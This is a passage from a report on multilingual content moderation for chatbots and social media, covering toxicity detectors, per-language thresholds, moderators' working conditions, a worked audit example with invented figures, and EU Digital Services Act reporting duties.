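A list of toxic words takes few resources, and native speakers can update it without retraining a model. Such a list detects toxicity poorly on its own, as the results on RTP-LX showed, but a language model could use it as a hint.

In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested lists of toxic words for rewriting comments rather than moderating them. They asked models to make rude comments in 15 languages polite while keeping the meaning. They used a program to find listed words in each comment, then told the model in the prompt which ones to remove.

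The main score multiplies ratings for non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency. GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.41 with the list. The gain came from staying closer to the original text, while its non-toxicity rating fell from 0.82 to 0.74. A moderator who mainly wants to remove toxicity would therefore prefer the version without the list. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved on both non-toxicity and similarity with the list.

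The lists differ greatly in length, with 133 entries for Hindi and 141,000 for Russian. El Attar and colleagues attribute this to the resources available, not to how people swear. A few common swear words produced most of the matches. Hindi in Latin letters remained difficult, probably in part because people spell the same word in several ways. The trial also left out insults that contain no toxic word.

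A word list could be more useful for new slang, since someone can add a word the day it appears. But coded insults are often ordinary words. Blocking every message that contains "shuttlecock" would mostly block messages about badminton, so it is safer to have a model or a reviewer look more closely at messages containing such words.

### Training the chatbot to be less toxic

Developers can also try to prevent toxic replies instead of catching them. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that training in English alone can reduce toxicity in many other languages.

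Researchers trained models with direct preference optimisation, a method that gives a model pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely. They used 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They then had the models continue RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts for which a small model called mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because the training changed under 2% of those models' parameters.

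The English training reduced toxicity in other languages partly because the languages share some of the model's neurons. Li and colleagues found neurons in mGPT that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and make toxic words in several languages more likely. The training made these neurons less active. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because mGPT represents them less like English.

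The training also made the continuations less fluent by an automatic measure, and often less varied. English training may not teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests in every language. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals carried over poorly, even to Chinese.

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much less consistent results with a simpler method in *Breaking mBad!*. They trained the multilingual model Aya Expanse on 300 harmless sentences in one language at a time, then measured the toxicity of its continuations across seven languages. The average toxicity score before training was 23.1 out of 100.

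| Training language | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Training on Hindi or Chinese made the model more toxic on average, and training on English made it slightly more toxic. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 2.3 for English, but its table lists that figure for Arabic.) One likely reason these results differ from Li and colleagues' is that this training used only a few hundred harmless sentences and no toxic examples for the model to learn to avoid.

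Both teams scored toxicity with Perspective. In Beniwal and colleagues' experiment, German had the highest score before any training, as expected from Perspective's known error. People therefore need to check the German results in particular.

It is also hard to predict which languages the training will carry over to. Li and colleagues found that it worked better in languages where a model could reliably match English sentences to their translations. According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), a language's share of the model's original training data is a better predictor, and developers should be cautious about relying on transfer at all.

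*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* warns that this kind of training can suppress dialect and language about people's identities. For example, a chatbot that avoided mentioning gay people might score as less toxic but serve gay users worse.

### A separate threshold for each language

Changing a detector's threshold is easier than changing its model. If a detector scores harmless German messages too high, a moderator can raise the German threshold until the detector flags the same share of harmless messages in German as in English. But even if the error rates matched exactly, a flag would not be equally reliable in both languages.

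Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in two languages. In one, 6% of messages are toxic, and in the other 1% are. For 10,000 messages in each:

| | 6% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 600 | 100 |
| Toxic messages flagged | 480 | 80 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 94 | 99 |
| Flag rate | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 84% | 45% |

The detector is equally good in both languages, yet most of its flags in the second are wrong. This is the base-rate problem. With *p* for the true rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate,

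precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*R* / *F*).

When two languages have different true rates of toxicity (*p*), a moderator cannot give them the same recall (*R*), false positive rate (*F*) and precision. The only exceptions are a detector that never flags a harmless message and one that catches nothing toxic.

Raising precision in the second language to 84% while keeping recall at 80% would require cutting the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.16%. Raising the detector's threshold alone is unlikely to achieve this, because the detector would then miss more toxic messages. The moderator would have to accept lower recall or find a detector that better separates toxic messages from harmless ones.

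Aiming for equal flag rates would be worse. The detector would have to flag 5.7% of messages in the second language, or 574 out of 10,000. Only 100 of the 10,000 are toxic, so at least 474 of the flags, or 83%, would be wrong.

Equal false positive rates at least give harmless messages the same protection in both languages, since each has a 1% chance of being flagged. But if every flag closed an account, 55% of closures in the second language would be mistakes, so a human should check flags in that language before any account is closed.

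Qwen3Guard shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Across the safety tests in *AprielGuard*, its strict setting had a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 18%, while its loose setting had 87% and 9%. If those rates held in a log where 5% of messages were harmful, precision would be 22% in the strict setting and 34% in the loose one. If 1% were harmful, precision would be 5% in the strict setting and 9% in the loose one.

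The strict setting caught many more harmful prompts in Aya Red-teaming, but on ToxicChat, which consists of ordinary requests to a chatbot, its F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the loose setting. A company that chose its setting by testing only on harmful prompts would probably get worse results on ordinary traffic.

Setting a good threshold for a language requires data in that language. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 harmless messages. Measuring recall takes more, because where 1% of messages are toxic, native speakers would have to read about 10,000 random messages to find 100 toxic ones.

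Changing the threshold also can't fix a detector that ranks messages badly. In Bell and colleagues' trial, the best detector for untranslated Thai had an AUC of 0.57, so at any useful threshold it would miss many toxic messages or flag many harmless ones. Translation raised the AUC to 0.67, which changing the threshold could not have done.

### One shared system or separate ones

A guard model shared across languages can cover those that have no detector of their own, and it applies one policy to all of them. It also suits people who mix languages, because there is no need to route each message to, say, a Hindi or an English detector. If each language had its own threshold, a user might get an insult through by adding a few words in the language with the more lenient threshold.

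There is good but incomplete evidence that the best shared models work well on text that mixes languages. On a set of harmful requests that combine languages, Bansal and Mishra report F1 scores of 0.93 for the smaller CREST, 0.91 for the larger PolyGuard, 0.77 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.53 for DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard. If every request in the set is harmful, these scores correspond to recall of about 87%, 83%, 62% and 36%. The results don't show how often the models flag harmless mixed-language messages.

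The case for separate systems is that speakers of a language can teach the detector their own insults and correct its errors without affecting anyone else. Bell and colleagues' results seem to support separate systems. A Russian detector trained on Russian comments had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the best detector trained on other data. In all six languages that allowed this comparison, detectors did better when their training data resembled the test data.

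Detoxify's "multilingual" model, which is shared across languages, did best in Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish. Single-language detectors did best only in German and Russian. The best detectors had all been trained on data that resembled the test data, so a shared model could gain much of the same advantage from suitable local examples.

Bramhecha and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one model on all eleven languages and a separate model for each. Averaged over the ten Indian languages, the shared model had an F1 of 0.845 for prompts and 0.836 for replies, compared with 0.843 and 0.827 for the separate models. Kannada was the clearest exception, where the separate model scored 0.015 higher on prompts and 0.039 higher on replies.

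The result seems to favor sharing slightly, but the comparison barely tested the main strength of separate models. Most of their training data came from the same translated examples, so the Tamil model had no more opportunity to learn Tamil slang than the shared one did. A fairer trial would train both kinds of model on the same messages written by Tamil speakers, then test them on new ones.

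## The staff, audits and reporting that language-specific moderation needs

Creo's call for language-specific moderation could mean three policies. A company could keep one set of rules and measure how often its detectors and reviewers make mistakes in each language. It could adapt the rules to what words and behaviour mean locally. Or it could enforce its rules more strictly in languages where detectors flag more messages.

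### One set of rules, checked in every language

A company that keeps the same rules everywhere tries to catch the same share of threats in Tamil as in English, without flagging more harmless messages. Much of what is known about how this works comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights nonprofit. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares CDT's studies of four languages. It reports that Meta, X and YouTube use broadly uniform rules. Company staff told the researchers that uniform rules treat users equally and give governments less room to demand changes. Moderators liked having only one policy to learn.

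Uniform rules can leave out local harms, though. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Better error checks wouldn't fix this, since a reviewer who left such a post up would be applying the rules correctly.

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, suggest ways to measure whether a detector treats languages equally. One is an equalised odds ratio, which takes the smaller of two numbers:

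min(lower recall / higher recall, lower false positive rate / higher false positive rate).

Suppose a moderation classifier has a recall of 80% in English and 72% in Polish, and false positive rates of 1% and 2%. The ratio for recall is 0.9 and the ratio for false positives is 0.5, so the overall ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the false positive rates were 0.01% and 0.02%, a difference that would affect very few people. A company should therefore publish the rates themselves along with any ratio.

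### Rules adapted to local meaning

Adapting rules makes sense when the same words or images mean different things in different places. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more often means "gay" in Kenya. A reviewer who knew only the Kenyan meaning could mistake a Tanzanian greeting for an insult.

TikTok goes further and varies what it allows by place. Its moderators told CDT that they removed Tanzanian videos showing khat, a stimulant leaf, but allowed Kenyan ones. They also removed videos from the Gulf that showed women in short sleeves, but left up similar videos from Tunisia. Moderators often forgot which interpretation of the rules applied where.

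The more serious objection is that local rules can enforce local prejudice. Elswah and colleagues warn that these rules may suppress speech about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people where it challenges dominant norms. A company can avoid some of this by adapting how reviewers interpret words while prohibiting the same harms everywhere. For example, reviewers would learn both meanings of *shoga*, but the rule against homophobic abuse wouldn't change.

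### Stricter enforcement where flag rates are higher

Differences in base rates are a statistical reason to be stricter in some languages. A message with a given score is more likely to be toxic in a language where toxic messages are more common. So a company that wanted to review every message with at least a 30% chance of being toxic would use a lower threshold in that language.

The objection is that this holds people responsible for what other speakers of their language write. Two users could send messages with the same toxicity score, and only one would face a review or lose their account.

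The policy is even worse if the detector's errors cause the higher flag rate. Perspective, for example, gives German text inflated toxicity scores. Suppose messages in two languages are equally toxic, but the detector's false positive rate is 4% in one and 1% in the other. A company that mistook the extra flags for more toxic behaviour might lower the threshold in the first language. If that doubled the false positive rate to 8%, a harmless message in that language would be eight times as likely to be flagged as one in the other.

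A low flag rate can be just as misleading. Some Quechua speakers told CDT that they posted in Quechua when they expected platforms to remove the same message in Spanish, because nobody seemed to be moderating Quechua. Platforms that based enforcement on flag rates would give Quechua even less attention.

Flag rates can still help a company plan how many reviewers it needs, once native speakers have checked a sample of the flags. Mukherjee and Mathew would instead direct investment by risk, which they write as R = *f*(Vulnerability, Service Impact). Vulnerability covers conditions such as conflict or many young users, and service impact covers how much people rely on the service and how badly it works for them. They don't specify *f*, so two companies could use the same formula and choose different languages to invest in.

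### What CDT found in four languages

CDT's researchers interviewed 69 people between March 2024 and April 2025, including moderators, company staff and digital-rights advocates. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, held four roundtables with 39 language-technology experts, and ran five focus groups for Maghrebi Arabic.

| Language | Countries | Survey respondents | Said a platform had removed or restricted their content |
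|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 58% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22% |

These percentages don't measure moderation errors. Some of the removals may have been correct, and the respondents are not a random sample of speakers, because local partner organisations distributed the survey. A low figure could also mean that a platform removed little content of any kind, including abuse. In *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025), Tamil speakers describe both feeds full of abuse in Tamil and removals of posts they considered harmless, such as old newspaper clippings about Sri Lanka's civil war.

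The interviews are more useful for learning how the mistakes happen. Companies often treated a language as one market and hired wherever it was convenient. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that Arabic-speaking moderators received posts from any Arab country, regardless of which dialect the moderators spoke. The same word can have different meanings across dialects. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

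Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Kiswahili content from across East Africa. A former moderator said that when Tanzanian posts confused her team, they asked the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. An analyst from the same country as the moderators can repeat their mistake and record it as a correct decision.

One company machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former moderators said some abusive Quechua terms stayed up because they had no Spanish equivalent and so didn't clearly break any rule. Moderators sometimes received Tamil posts in English translation, with no indication of the original language.

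Some moderators review content in languages they don't know. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes an Amharic speaker at TikTok's Kenyan hub who received videos in languages such as Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if he saw nothing wrong in the pictures and nobody had complained. He took it down if many people had reported it, so a large enough group of users could in effect decide for him. Chamisa develops moderation technology, but the moderator's account comes from the *Christian Science Monitor*. A researcher told the *Al Jazeera Journalism Review* that something similar happens in Southeast Asia, where companies hire in one market and expect staff to speak all the region's languages.

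JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, assigns moderators to posts from their own countries, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. Digital-rights activists praised the results, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has no error rates to compare with those of other platforms. The site has about three million users a day and relies mostly on human moderators, which would be expensive for a much larger service.

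All four studies concern social media, where other users can report a post that moderators missed. Usually nobody else sees a private chat with a chatbot, so the chatbot company has to look for missed messages itself.

### A worked audit in one language

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages in Polish each month, and its toxicity detector flags 20,000 of them at a threshold of 0.5. To audit the detector, the company draws random samples of flagged and unflagged messages and hides the scores. Three native speakers separately label each message using a written definition of toxicity, and the majority decides. The chatbot's replies need their own audit because the detector may make different errors on them.

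These are the invented results:

| | Messages | Sample | Toxic in sample | Estimated toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 3,920 |

The detector caught an estimated 12,000 of 15,920 toxic messages, so its recall is about 75%. It also flagged 8,000 of about 984,000 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 0.8%.

The false positive rate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 0.9%. The estimate of recall is much less certain because it depends on only eight missed messages. Allowing for chance, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 7,700, which puts recall between 61% and 88%.

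Narrowing that range to between 71% and 80% would take about 15,400 unflagged messages. At 20 seconds per message for each of the three labellers, this would take 257 hours of work, compared with 33 hours for the original 2,000. Audits need the most labelling when a good detector is used in a language with little toxicity, because misses are rarest there. If misses were ten times rarer, finding the same number would take ten times as many messages.

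### Sampling by score

The company can save labour by reading more of the unflagged messages that nearly reached the threshold. Suppose the 3,920 missed messages are distributed like this:

| Detector's score | Unflagged messages | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 49,000 | 3,528 | 7.2% |
| Below 0.1 | 931,000 | 392 | 0.04% |

A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 100 messages from the upper band. The company could instead take 800 from the upper band and 1,200 from the lower one. It would then scale up each result separately, so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the total:

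estimated misses = Σ *N* × (*t* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of messages in a band, *n* is the number sampled and *t* is the number of those that are toxic.

The standard error of the estimate, its typical error due to chance, falls from about 1,380 missed messages to 710. A simple random sample would have to include about 7,600 messages to be as precise.

Sampling by score works only if the detector gives the messages it misses higher scores than most harmless ones. If it doesn't recognise a local insult, it may score the insult close to zero. If all 3,920 misses were in the lower band, the standard error would be about 1,740, larger than with a random sample of the same size. The method could therefore work worst in the languages where a detector most needs an audit.

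To guard against this, the company could separately sample messages that a second detector flags or that contain words from a list written by native speakers. It should also keep a large sample of the lowest-scoring messages. If none of 1,200 low-scoring messages is toxic, the true share could still be about 0.25%, or more than 2,300 of the 931,000 messages.

### Choosing thresholds and handling appeals

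The same labels show what would happen at other thresholds. Continuing the invented example:

| Threshold | Messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9,000 | 1,350 | 48% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 16,500 | 85% | 45% |

The company could use both thresholds, blocking messages that score above 0.8 and sending those between 0.3 and 0.8 to Polish-speaking reviewers. The reviewers would get 21,000 messages a month, or about 700 a day. Some of the moderators CDT interviewed each had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day, which left little time to investigate anything unfamiliar. If each reviewer handled 200 a day, the Polish queue would need three or four reviewers on duty every day. The company should test the new thresholds on a fresh sample before relying on them, since thresholds usually perform better on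 the data used to choose them.

Automatic blocking would still stop 1,350 harmless messages a month, so users need a way to appeal. Elswah and colleagues recommend telling them which rule they broke, whether a person or a program made the decision, and whether the program had been trained on their language. The explanation should be in Polish, and a Polish speaker who wasn't involved in the first decision should review the appeal. The company also has to make clear that a filter blocked the message, because the user may otherwise think the chatbot declined to answer.

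Mukherjee and Mathew suggest comparing how often appeals succeed in different languages. But a high success rate could mean either that the first decisions were poor or that the appeal reviewers were good. They also point out that some users may not know they can appeal. Appeals can't replace the audit, because nobody appeals against a toxic message that the detector missed.

### Privacy, annotators' welfare and dialects

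Reading private chats is more intrusive than reading public posts, so the company should remove names, addresses and account details before anyone labels the messages. The software that removes them needs testing in Polish, because it may find English names but miss Polish ones. Even with those details removed, a labeller in a small language community might recognise a user from the events described. The company could show labellers one message at first and reveal previous messages only if they ask, since they sometimes need that context to understand an insult.

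Sampling by score protects privacy by reducing the number of messages people read, but it makes the work more unpleasant. The random sample of 2,000 unflagged messages contained eight toxic ones, while the sample chosen by score would contain about 58. Mixing the toxic messages with harmless ones and dividing them among more people would limit how much toxic content each person sees.

The moderators CDT interviewed had far worse conditions. In Elswah's Maghrebi Arabic study, they earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, with a possible $100 bonus. One had to judge about 170 videos a day, spending between 20 seconds and a minute on each. Several described anxiety, depression or insomnia. In Kenya, moderators had one hour a day for lunch, bathroom breaks and recovering from what they had seen, and their managers forbade them to tell their families what the job involved.

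Poor conditions also make the labels worse. Experienced moderators leave, and their replacements need time to learn the rules. Companies train detectors on moderators' decisions, so hurried mistakes can carry over into the next model. Elswah and colleagues recommend judging moderators on accuracy rather than on how many items they complete.

Finding the right labellers is harder when a language has many dialects. An audit of "Arabic" with only Egyptian labellers could produce good results for a detector that fails in Morocco. The company could sample messages by country and recruit labellers from each, although a user's location doesn't always reveal their dialect. Quechua may need several audits, because its varieties differ greatly and have no single spelling in everyday use.

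### What European law requires companies to report

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of this information. All but the smallest online services must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, including what their automated tools are for, how accurate they are and how often they may be wrong.

Article 42 adds a requirement for the largest services to report every six months. Very large online platforms must state how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, and what qualifications and language skills those people have. They must also break down the accuracy of their automated tools by language.

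The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which puts it among the largest services regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission announced the decision on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

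The category matters because Article 42 requires both platforms and search engines to report every six months, but its paragraph on languages names only platforms. On that wording, OpenAI won't have to publish the number of its Polish-speaking moderators or its detectors' accuracy in Polish, even after January. This could change if the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a platform. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission already calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

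In December 2026, ChatGPT has only the general duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. They say the new duties will apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear how far the duties will apply to conversations that don't involve a search, such as a request for an erotic story.

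The law also defines content moderation in terms of content that users provide, which fits their messages to a chatbot much better than the chatbot's replies. OpenAI might therefore be able to leave checks on replies out of its moderation figures.

Another of the new duties, in Article 34, requires very large search engines to consider regional and linguistic aspects when they assess the risks their services pose. The Commission could use this to ask how well ChatGPT's safeguards work in Polish, but Article 34 doesn't require a table of error rates.

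The law can cover other chatbots when they are part of a service it regulates. X is a very large online platform, so its duties may extend to what Grok posts there. A separate Grok app or website wouldn't automatically have the same duties.

### What the published figures leave out

TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos in Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, according to Chamisa. The increase could reflect more harmful videos, more videos overall, better detection or more mistakes. The figures Chamisa cites don't separate Swahili from English or Luo, and TikTok declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover.

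Article 42's breakdown by language would be an improvement, but it covers only the official languages of EU countries, leaving out Russian, Ukrainian and Arabic, which many people in the EU speak. A count of moderators is also hard to interpret without the number of messages they review, and the same person may be counted under two languages.

The accuracy figures depend on what a company chooses to measure, because Articles 15 and 42 don't prescribe a method. Suppose a detector removes 10,000 messages, of which 1,500 are harmless. If the senders of 5% of those harmless messages appeal and all of them win, the company reverses 75 decisions. It could then report an error rate of 0.75%, although 15% of its removals were wrong. Neither percentage includes the toxic messages the detector missed.

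A report based on the Polish audit would be much more informative. It could give recall and the false positive rate with their confidence intervals, the definition of toxicity, the number of messages labelled and the dialects the labellers spoke, all without publishing anyone's messages.
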